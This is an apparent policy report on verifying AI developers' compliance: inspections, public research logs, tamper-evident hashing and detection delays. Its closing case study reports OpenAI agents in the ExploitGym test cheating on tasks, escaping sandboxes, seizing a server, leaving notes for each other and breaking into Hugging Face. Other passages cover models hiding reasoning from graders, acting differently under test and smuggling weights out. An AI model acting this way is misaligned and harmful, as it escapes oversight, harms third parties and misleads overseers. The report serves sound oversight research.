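Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular face-to-face interviews, because a developer might otherwise block employees from contacting inspectors. If the inspectors choose whom to interview and speak to many people, the developer will find it harder to trace a candid answer back to one employee.

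### Outputs, internals and training records

Inspectors with access only to a model's outputs can send it prompts and read the answers. A working answer to a dangerous request proves that the model has the ability. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a better prompt or some extra training might bring it out, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

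Inspectors with access to a model's internals can examine its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while working on an answer. They can search these for information that the answer leaves out, though the methods for interpreting them are imperfect. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model to test for hidden skills.

Knowing how a model is built can also let inspectors prove things that they could not prove from any number of sample answers. METR used information about the companies' designs to establish that their most capable models could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them in the chain of thought.

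Training records show how the model came to behave as it does. They include the code, settings and logs, and the scores the model received. They can show whether a model that never mentions cheating is honest or learned in training not to mention it.

| Access to | Value for Rule 1, the 20% compute cap | Value for Rule 2, the chain-of-thought rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and chain of thought | None | A hint, if the reasoning looks suspiciously clean |
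| Weights and activations | None | Some evidence that the written reasoning does not match the model's internal processing |
| Training and computing records | Direct evidence of what the declared chips did | Direct evidence of what the grader read, if the records are genuine |

Complete access to a model can be useless for checking some rules and inadequate for others, so inspectors should negotiate for the records relevant to their question, even if they have to give up some access to the model.

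Documents that staff wrote for their own use, before anyone planned an inspection, are harder to tailor to inspectors than answers prepared for the inspection. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, for example, it received existing internal documents as well as written answers to its questions and spoken answers in interviews with key employees.

### Publishing the findings

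Inspectors' right to publish has varied widely between inspections. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary could not tell how much was missing.

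METR had more freedom in an earlier review of a report on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model. It read the unredacted report and then publicly assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them (METR, 2026).

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, but nothing else. UA.News adds that METR may describe the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access so far. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow reviews and need the company's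 permission to publish.

In an assessment begun under a separate arrangement, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

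Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would show others how to go faster. This is a reasonable defence, but it would be much weaker in a dispute over Rule 2, because competitors would gain little from learning whether a grader had read the chain of thought.

Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust that the inspectors are honest, competent and independent, and that the developer showed them genuine records. Cotra thinks inspectors should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust the inspectors not to lie, but they could form their own views on difficult scientific questions and identify inspectors who were incompetent or too friendly to the developer.

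An inspector's public disagreement with a developer is some evidence of independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's access still depended on Anthropic's consent.

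### Filtered transparency and its stricter form

The AI Futures Project's filtered transparency proposal would make restricted inspection permanent. Researchers and their chips would be inside a guarded boundary, along with American and Chinese auditors who could see enough to check that both countries were keeping their agreement. Any information could enter, but only three things could leave: reports approved by both sides, with redactions where necessary; model weights going to the data centres that serve customers; and the researchers.

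The main weakness is that researchers can easily remember ideas for training a frontier model, even though they cannot memorise its weights. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 47% of algorithmic progress would leak under filtered transparency, compared with 67% under total research transparency. If that is about right, filtering the reports would protect far fewer secrets than the term "filtered transparency" suggests, and would still keep much of the evidence from the public.

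The stricter form, which the group calls algorithmic security, would keep researchers and auditors on site and stop them from communicating any information to the outside, because someone could hide fragments of the model weights in a harmless-looking report. Weights could still go to the data centres that serve customers. The group estimates that leakage would fall to 14%.

Under these terms, the governments would have to trust the auditors inside. Outsiders would know too little to question a decision to allow a dangerous training run, and the auditors could not consult independent experts outside the site. The auditors would presumably need at least one agreed signal to report a violation, since otherwise nobody could act on what they found. A government choosing this system should therefore worry as much about selecting the auditors, and how living among the researchers might affect their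 judgement, as about securing the site.

### Managed access in chemical weapons inspections

Arms inspectors had to balance evidence against secrecy long before AI developers did. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member state can request a "challenge" inspection of a site in another member state if it suspects a violation there. The site may be an ordinary chemical plant whose owners have valuable processes to protect, or a military base with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

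Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's system of managed access, the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate how much the inspectors will see in each part of the site. The treaty text, reproduced in US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists measures the state can take, such as removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. The state can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals covered by the treaty or their breakdown products, so that the test does not reveal a commercial recipe. It can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of entering all of them.

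In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors can sometimes establish that a vessel is not part of a weapons programme without learning what it makes. Their final report assesses how much access and cooperation they received, so the other members will find out if the state obstructs them.

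No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Practice exercises have tested the procedure, but there is little evidence of how well it would work against a government determined to cheat.

Inspectors could adapt managed access to Rule 1 fairly easily. The developer would replace project names with numbers and list the chip-hours and declared purpose of each job. Inspectors would pick jobs at random and see just enough of each to tell whether it was serving customers or training a model. The developer could hide customers' conversations and the training method. Inspectors would still need another way to search for undeclared sites.

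For Rule 2, inspectors could run the same paired-transcript test as an auditor, but without seeing the grading code. The developer would run the grader on the inspectors' transcripts in front of them and reveal only whether the scores consistently differed within pairs. The tasks, the scoring formula and the model's design could all remain secret.

However, a hidden program is harder to trust than a covered tank, because the developer could write a harmless grader just for the demonstration. To rule this out, the developer could give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the grader at the start of each training run. This is a short code calculated from the program that changes if anyone edits it. A match at the inspection would show that the developer had not altered the grader since the run began, but not that the run had used it. To check that, the inspectors would have to rerun part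 of the training, as auditors would, and the developer would have to reveal much more to them or to a device that both sides trusted.

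## How a real-time public log of AI research would work

A real-time public log would keep AI research records open unless there was a specific reason to close them, whereas in a restricted inspection they stay closed unless the developer agrees to open them. No frontier AI developer runs such a log. The most detailed design is in the AI Futures Project's transparency supplement to *AI 2040*, which describes how total research transparency could work under Plan A.

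### Research sites and customer sites

The design divides data centres into two types. Inference data centres would serve customers and could run only models on an approved list. Research data centres would handle experiments and training, which is everything a developer needs to produce new weights. Companies would still own and operate their research data centres, but several companies would share a campus.

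A developer could defeat this arrangement by secretly training models at an inference site. Engineers could make that impractical by slowing the connections between the chips there. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while answering a customer's query takes far fewer chips. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that such limits would make training at these sites extremely inefficient.

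American and Chinese auditors would use their own monitoring devices to check that each company's machines at a research site recorded their activity. Kokotajlo suggested adding auditors from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. A public log would still need inspectors on site because people reading it elsewhere cannot tell whether a developer has left something out.

### The three databases

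Each research site would sort its information into three databases.

| Database | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, activations, some datasets and some hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) | Nobody directly, including the company's own staff |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and chains of thought | Researchers on site; everyone else by request |
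| Transparent public | A record of all information entering or leaving the site | Anyone |

Suppose a researcher outside the site starts a training run. The command enters the site and any results sent back leave it, so both appear in the public database. The training code and the model's reasoning go into the transparent internal database, and the weights go into the opaque one. An outsider who notices the command can ask to see the grading program. Once a copy leaves the site, it also goes into the public database, where anyone can read it.

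The public log would start out incomplete, showing only what researchers sent and received and whatever anyone had requested. The AI Futures Project expects this to reveal almost all algorithms immediately, since so many people would want to see them.

Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* that keeping the weights from the company's own researchers would be a big change. Researchers could still train and test a model by sending commands, but they could not open the file containing its weights. This would make theft by an employee harder, though somebody would still have to maintain the machines.

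### What outsiders could do

The internal database would be far too large to download, so outsiders would usually ask for an analysis. For example, they might ask an AI inside the data centre to list every run in which a grader received the chain of thought, and only that list would need to leave the data centre.

Outside researchers could also buy compute at the research site and run their own experiments, with the same access as the company's researchers. They could test checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) or watch a model's error rate fall during training. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance. With this access, its staff could follow up a strange result the same afternoon, and other scientists could repeat the experiment.

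Money would still limit who could investigate. The AI Futures Project proposes a continuous auction for the right to send data out of the site. Universities might be outbid by rival developers, who would often be looking for useful algorithms rather than violations, although everyone could read whatever the winners requested. A developer with something to hide might also bid up the price to delay an awkward request. Regulators could reduce both problems by reserving some capacity for approved investigators.

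The public database would also record queries, so if an investigator asked about one grader, the developer would know which one they suspected. The EU avoids this problem in its own evaluations by letting officials have the developer switch off its logging. Readers of a public log could instead request every grader at once to hide which one they suspected.

### What would stay private

Most customers would keep their privacy, but the protection would depend on what they were doing and which model they used. For ordinary uses, including medicine and law, a provider could delete each conversation as soon as the model had answered. It could promise full deletion only for models behind the frontier.

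If someone used an AI for riskier work, such as research related to engineered pandemics or building robots or chipmaking equipment, the inference site would have to log what the AI did. Guards would carry all of these logs, and some ordinary logs, to the research sites for safety researchers to study. Since anyone could buy access to a research site, the rules would need to specify who counted as a safety researcher and which logs other people could search.

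Much of the training data and some hyperparameters would also stay private. Hiding hyperparameters could matter for Rule 2, because a single setting may determine whether a grader reads the chain of thought. A government that adopted the design should list exactly what a developer may put in the opaque database, and should not let the developer add to the list on its own.

### What the bandwidth limit protects

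The AI Futures Project would limit the data leaving a research site to about 1 megabyte a second to make the model's weights harder to steal. At that rate, at most 86.4 gigabytes could leave in a day. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a thief who controlled the whole channel would need about 11.6 days to copy it out.

| Share of the channel the thief uses | Time to remove a 1-terabyte model |
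|---|---|
| 100% | 11.6 days |
| 10% | 116 days |
| 1% | About 3 years |

Over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection, the same theft would take about 13 minutes. A limit of 1 megabyte a second makes it much slower, so a thief couldn't finish in an afternoon but could within a fortnight. The limit therefore prevents the theft only if someone notices and cuts the connection in time. Kokotajlo suggested to 80,000 Hours that a bandwidth limit could make it impossible for the weights to leave through the cable, but at this speed that is true only over short periods.

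A thief who took over the whole channel would be easy to notice, because nobody else's requests would get through, but one who used a tenth of it and disguised the weights as experimental results might escape attention for months. Outsiders could search the public database for suspicious files, since everything that left would appear there, but encrypted weights look like random numbers, and so might some genuine data. The thief could also cut the 11.6 days to about six by storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte. If five sites held copies of the model and each had its own 1-megabyte allowance, a thief with access to all of them could take a fifth of the model from each.

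The limit would not cover the connection developers need for sending finished models' weights to the inference sites. The AI Futures Project accepts that this connection must be fast. It would need its own guards and encryption, and a competent thief would probably try it first.

The limit on how much data can leave the site would also restrict honest readers. A research site with 10,000 chips, each generating 1,000 tokens (short pieces of words) a second at about 4 bytes per token, would produce 40 megabytes of text every second. Even if compression reduced this to 10 megabytes, a limit of 1 megabyte a second would let out only a tenth of the models' reasoning. People who wanted to study all of it would have to run their analysis inside the site.

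### Making the log tamper-evident

A log is poor evidence if the developer can quietly rewrite it. The standard protection uses hashes, the digital fingerprints that inspectors could use to check whether a grader had changed. Each new entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it.

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and an engineer edits entry 400. The entry's hash changes, so it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 401. The engineer would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the edit, and anyone who had saved the hash of entry 1,000 would see that it had changed. In such an append-only log, the developer can add a correction at the end but cannot remove the original entry without leaving evidence.

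Checking a chain of a billion entries from the beginning would be slow, so large logs usually arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. The root changes if anyone alters any entry. To prove that a record is in a log of a billion entries, the operator supplies about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. The reader's computer combines them with the record and checks that the result matches the root. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's.

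These checks work only if people outside the company keep copies of the roots. Otherwise, the developer could rebuild the entire log and nobody could prove it. Universities, foreign governments and rival companies could each save the latest root every minute. They should also save the released records, because a hash can show that a record has changed but cannot restore the original.

The developer could also keep two logs. It could show officials one that includes a forbidden training run and show the public another that omits it. Each log would pass every test described so far. An official and a member of the public would discover the deception if they compared roots, so they need a routine way to compare them that the developer does not control.

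A root typically takes up 32 bytes, so a research site could publish a new one every second, covering everything in both internal databases, and use only about 0.003% of the outgoing channel. The public would not see the records at that point, but the developer would be committed to them, because any record it released later would have to match a root that outsiders already held.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the same idea to private checks. Devices called network taps would record the data moving between machines, and the developer would be committed to those records before anyone examined them. Verifiers would then pick some records at random and check them on isolated computers. A developer that wanted to tamper with the evidence would have to do so before it knew which records the verifiers would pick.

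The hashes protect a false entry just as well as a true one, so someone still needs to check what goes into the log.

### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Web browsers already depend on public logs of this kind. When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that the site belongs to the bank. Many authorities can issue a certificate for any website. If one makes a mistake, or hackers break into it, an impostor may be able to pose as the bank.

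Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers began developing after a serious break-in at a Dutch certificate authority in 2011, records certificates in public logs. Laurie (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, explains that interested parties, especially the owners of the websites named in the certificates, can use the logs to find wrongly issued certificates, but the logs do not stop an authority from issuing them.

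An authority sends each certificate to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to add the certificate within a set period. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack these timestamps, so authorities have a strong reason to use the logs. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request. An earlier draft by Laurie describes how to catch a dishonest operator. Comparing roots exposes an operator that shows different people different versions of the log, and a signed timestamp with no matching entry after the set period proves that the operator broke its promise.

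In September 2015, Google discovered that the logs contained a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. An authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued it during a test. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google then searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec looked again and found another 164, as well as 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered. After further problems, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates altogether in 2018. The logs let outsiders check the company's account of what had gone wrong, which they can rarely do after an incident at an AI developer.

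Another case shows how long a public record can go unread. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of an internet service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only when outsiders reported them around the start of September 2025. Its alert system had missed them, even though Cloudflare sells security services and helps run the logs.

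A log of AI research would be harder to check than a log of website certificates. A website owner can search a certificate log for its own name and spot any certificate it didn't request. But a violation of Rule 2 might be one line in a large program, and no particular person outside the developer would have an obvious reason to look for it.

It would also be harder to make developers use the log. Browsers reject a certificate without a timestamp, but training code runs whether or not anyone records it. Certificates may become even more closely tied to logs, as *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new type with public logging built in. Governments could set a similar requirement for AI by barring a model from inference sites unless its training record was in the log. That would give developers a reason to log the models they wanted to sell, but not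 those they meant to use only for research.

### What "real time" means

Nobody can act on a log entry until a machine has recorded it, the site has released it and someone has read it. Recording can be delayed even in Certificate Transparency, where a log has traditionally had up to 24 hours to add a certificate after issuing a timestamp as a promise to do so. Some newer logs add the certificate before they issue the timestamp.

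An AI research site could record a command within seconds, and the public would see it almost at once if it came from outside. Records created inside the site would stay there until someone requested them and obtained enough bandwidth to send them out. Sending a 50-kilobyte grading program would occupy the outgoing channel for a twentieth of a second, while a terabyte of transcripts would take nearly 12 days, as long as sending the stolen model.

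Reading the log would probably take longest. Software can search new entries as they arrive, but somebody has to write the search, and an expert has to decide whether a match is really a violation. Cotra expects outsiders to call out violations in real time, especially researchers at competing companies, because they have the most relevant knowledge and good incentives. That seems realistic for a dramatic change, such as a new model that reasons in neuralese. For routine rules, a government should pay people to monitor the log rather than assume volunteers will.

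### The two sample rules under a public log

Separating the two types of data centre would provide much of the verification that Rule 1 needs. If inference sites cannot train models efficiently, the research share is roughly the share of the developer's chips at research sites. A developer with 100,000 identical chips could then keep at most 20,000 of them at research sites.

The design also settles part of the argument over internal use. AI models that do AI research would have to run at a research site, so the compute a developer's model used to write training code would count towards the 20%. Some research would still go uncounted, because an engineer could ask a customer-facing model for coding help through an ordinary account, and thousands of such requests a day could add up.

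For Rule 2, anyone could request the grading code or buy compute and run the paired-transcript test. Government auditors might sample 50 of a developer's 500 training runs, while readers of a public log could check all 500. If the code and settings for each run took up 100 kilobytes, all 500 would total 50 megabytes and could leave the site in 50 seconds.

### What developers publish now

Frontier developers currently choose most of what the public sees, and they usually publish it after the work is finished. A new model often comes with a system card, a long report on its abilities and safety tests. Developers also publish safety frameworks, some research papers and, in a few cases, redacted risk reports.

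| Question | What outsiders can usually learn now | What they could learn from the log |
|---|---|---|
| How did the company train this model? | A general description | The code and prompts, on request |
| Did a grader read the chain of thought? | The company's own statement, if it makes one | The grading code for each recorded run |
| What unreleased models does the company have? | Whatever the company chooses to mention | Every recorded training run |
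| What happened in a safety incident? | The company's account, sometimes with an outside review | The original records, if the AI was running at a research site |

Kokotajlo complained to Lawfare that OpenAI had released only a few details of a recent incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. He argued that scientists would have had a much richer discussion if they could have seen the whole incident. But immediate publication could also have shown other attackers how to exploit security holes that nobody had fixed. A public log would need a way to withhold such details for a short time, with someone other than the developer deciding when to release them.

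Several Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models. This is almost the opposite of the AI Futures Project's design, since anyone can run the model but most of the research records stay private. Smaller projects come closer to the design. The American nonprofit Ai2 has released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, and Marin, a project that began at Stanford, has posted its experiments online while they were still running. But these researchers wanted to work in public and had no commercial lead to protect.

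### Objections, and the odds of adoption

Building the system would be affordable by the industry's standards. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and that the new requirements might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each later data centre. He thought a crash programme could get the new data centres working in six to 18 months.

Politics is a much bigger obstacle. Cotra notes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project expects leading developers and many American officials to object. Kokotajlo recalled that even within the project's own team, some of his co-authors thought more normal auditing would probably be enough, while he did not trust normal auditors.

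The group also admits that publication could discourage useful safety research. If every embarrassing result became public immediately, a company might stop looking for misbehaviour in its models. Under filtered transparency, it would have to share such results only with auditors and perhaps some other companies. A regulator could also require certain tests, so that companies could not avoid bad results by not looking for them.

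In replies to the launch post, *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter argued that governments should prefer policies they can reverse, and could not take back research once everyone had read it. This is a good reason to begin with a small trial, such as publishing only grading code. Another commenter questioned the group's claim that companies would lose interest in risky new algorithms if competitors could copy them at once. Being first might still be worth something, though presumably less than it is today, and nobody has tested how much less.

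80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the probability of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports a range of 3–15% from five of the authors, taken from their comparison of possible plans. Lawfare's host said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face attack. These figures are personal judgements about the whole plan, including the deal between the United States and China. If governments could agree to something similar without the full public log, the log must be less likely than the plan as a whole.

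A country could also try a public log without any deal, a case these estimates do not cover. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published tentative ideas for regulating American developers first. One of them, as Hamamoto describes it, would require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, to transparent safety work.

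## How quickly each method notices a violation and leads to action

A public log could record a forbidden training run within seconds, but the run would continue until someone with the authority to stop it did so. First, a record has to exist, someone outside the developer has to see it, and someone has to recognise it as a violation. An authority then has to decide what to do, and the developer has to comply or face a penalty. Detection delay is the time from the violation until an outsider recognises it, and the legal stages add further delay.

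| Stage | Periodic government audit | Restricted inspection | Real-time public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the act | Depends on the records the developer keeps | Depends on the records the developer keeps | Within seconds |
| Seeing the record | At the next audit | At the next visit, or the same day if inspectors work on site | As soon as someone asks for it |
| Recognising a violation | Weeks or months of analysis, with legal powers to demand more evidence | Weeks or months, if the terms let inspectors see enough | Hours, months or never, depending on who searches |
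| Deciding what to do | Officials hear the developer's reply and then decide | Inspectors pass on what the terms allow, and officials may need their own inquiry | Officials confirm what outsiders found, hear the reply and then decide |
| Enforcing the decision | Orders, fines and appeals | Orders, fines and appeals, if a government takes up the case | Orders, fines and appeals |

The AI Futures Project argues in its *AI 2040 transparency plan* that openness would help courts oversee AI development. Public evidence might well make a case easier to win, but the developer would still have the right to respond and appeal, and officials would have to check an outsider's analysis before acting on it. A public log can speed up informal responses more than legal ones, because victims can protect themselves, or an embarrassed company can stop a project, without waiting for a ruling.

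### The average delay

Suppose officials check a developer every T months, and each check has a probability p of catching a violation that is under way. Violations start at random times and continue until someone catches them. The first check then comes T/2 months after the start, on average. It takes an average of 1/p checks to catch the violation, so after the first check there are on average 1/p − 1 further intervals of T months:

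Average delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T/p − T/2

| Time between checks | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.3 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| 3 months | 1.8 months | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 1 month | 0.6 months | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |

These are averages, and some violations last much longer. With p = 0.5, one in eight would go undetected through three checks. The formula also treats each check as independent of the others. If auditors look at the same kind of record in the same way every year, they will probably keep missing whatever they missed the first time, and the real delay will be longer.

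A regulator with a fixed budget has to choose between frequent checks and thorough ones. Nuclear inspectors have argued about this for decades, and *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes a wide range of views on whether to put effort into faster or more sensitive detection. If five of a developer's 500 training runs break Rule 2, auditors who sample 184 runs once a year have a 90% chance of finding a violation at each check, and the average delay before they find one is 7.3 months. Sampling 46 runs each quarter lowers the chance per check to 38% but shortens the average delay to 6.3 months. This small gain disappears if each visit has a large fixed cost.

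### Adding the report and the legal process

People outside an audit team can't act on a finding until the team reports it. METR's review of how fast Anthropic was improving its models lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That is about 12 weeks from start to publication. An audit of similar length every quarter would keep the auditors at the developer almost permanently.

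Suppose the audit and its report take three months and the legal process another four. With p = 0.5, the average time from the start of a violation to a penalty would be 25 months under annual audits and 11.5 months under quarterly ones. Suppose that under a public log, an outsider recognises the violation after two weeks and officials need a month to confirm it. The total would be about 5.5 months, and the legal process would take up nearly three-quarters of that. A government that adopted a log would therefore lose much of the benefit of its speed unless it also had faster procedures or the power to order a temporary halt.

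Two weeks may be optimistic, because nobody is required to search the log. The same formula applies if each week of public searching counts as a check. If readers have a 10% chance of finding the violation each week, the average delay is 9.5 weeks. If the chance is 2%, the average delay is 49.5 weeks, which is longer than under a thorough annual audit.

### How much AI changes between checks

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold between annual audits and 32-fold over the 18 months that an average violation would last with p = 0.5. Auditors would arrive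 with tests designed for much weaker models, and some of the models in their last report would no longer be in use.

Even the data used to argue that this trend exaggerates progress show rapid change. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. But in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, a rise that an annual audit could miss entirely.

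The pace of AI progress can also change after legislators have set the interval between audits. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, though Infobae notes that the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it has doubled, an annual audit now covers about as much progress as an audit every two years would have covered before. A law could let the regulator shorten the interval as AI progress speeds up, so legislators would not have to amend it each time.

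### How nuclear inspectors choose their intervals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, estimates the conversion time, meaning how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the components of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time to detect a diversion should roughly match this estimate. The agency assumes that the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested its methods and has built the non-nuclear parts. It bases the frequency of its standard checks on these assumptions without needing evidence for them, because it presumes that nobody can rule them out.

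Plutonium metal would take an estimated seven to ten days to convert, plutonium in spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to 12 months. The IAEA's traditional detection goals for these materials are one month, three months and one year. The goal for plutonium metal is longer than its conversion time, presumably because weekly inspections would cost too much and disrupt the plants. The IAEA can accept slower detection in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity.

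The IAEA sets a separate goal for quantity. FDD (2017), an American think tank, explains that inspectors usually account for all the material over about a year, and visit more often to rule out an abrupt diversion in the meantime. In practice the agency gives more weight to the full accounting. Missing either goal is not in itself evidence that a country has diverted anything.

### An equivalent interval for AI

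For an AI rule, the equivalent of conversion time is how long a violation takes to produce an advantage or danger that officials could not easily undo. Officials would make a cautious assumption like the IAEA's, that the developer already had the chips, data and code it needed.

Under Rule 1, the advantage builds up gradually. A developer that uses 35% of its compute for research instead of 20% gets 1.75 months' worth of permitted research compute every month. After four months, it has gained three months' worth. If a government will tolerate no more than that gain, the government has four months to detect the violation and stop it. Quarterly audits with p = 0.5 would be too slow, even without counting the time needed to write a report. Monthly meter readings with p = 0.9 would detect the violation in about 19 days on average, leaving more than three months for the remaining steps.

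Under Rule 2, the danger begins when people start to rely on a model's chain of thought after the model has learned to hide things in it. A company may give a new model access to its internal systems during or soon after training. Officials would do better to require a check before the model gets that access than to choose a number of months.

The time between the start of a model's training and a security breach can be short. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training one of its models on 11 June 2026, and thirty days later copies of it broke into another company's servers.

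### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, and gave them a server, Artifactory, for downloading software. Many of the tasks were impossible, so agents looked for ways to cheat. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face's investigators inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

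In its technical report, OpenAI gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team sees both the notes and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
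| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory; they take it offline and rebuild it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
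| 20 July | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, noticed it first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses AI to sort through security signals. Its defences could still have been faster. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or gave them a high enough priority.

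When Hugging Face announced the attack, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose AI was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, having found stolen credentials in its own investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in, which was how OpenAI learned that its own agents might be the attackers.

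The detection delay therefore depends on what counts as the violation. Hugging Face shut out the intruders within three days of the break-in, but nine days passed before anyone knew where they had come from. If the violation was the forbidden internet access in May, the delay was about eight weeks before any outsider recognised it.

The public learned the rest over about a month. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. The next day, OpenAI (2026) explained that the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. The notes that agents had left in May came up in a conference talk on 5 August. Three weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

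### What each method would have changed

An annual audit would probably have come too early or too late. Sixty days passed between the first note on Artifactory and the break-in, so an audit on a random date would have had about a one-in-six chance of starting in that period. Even then, its report would probably have come out after the attack. An earlier audit could have helped by requiring OpenAI to decide in advance who must stop a test when agents escape from it. Staff noticed something wrong in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and OpenAI admits some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

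An inspector working at OpenAI with access to security alerts would have had the same three opportunities, without a test deadline to meet. But the inspector would have needed to understand the alerts and have permission to tell someone outside the company. The actual inspection began only after the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days on site and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) four weeks after the agreement. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training and the quality of OpenAI's response, so they could not examine why the warnings had failed.

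The investigators worked quickly for such a large case. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis and had to rely on much of it without checking it themselves. They caught several errors in it and expected that others remained. They revised their report substantially after each of two return visits, so a report published after the two days originally planned would have been worse.

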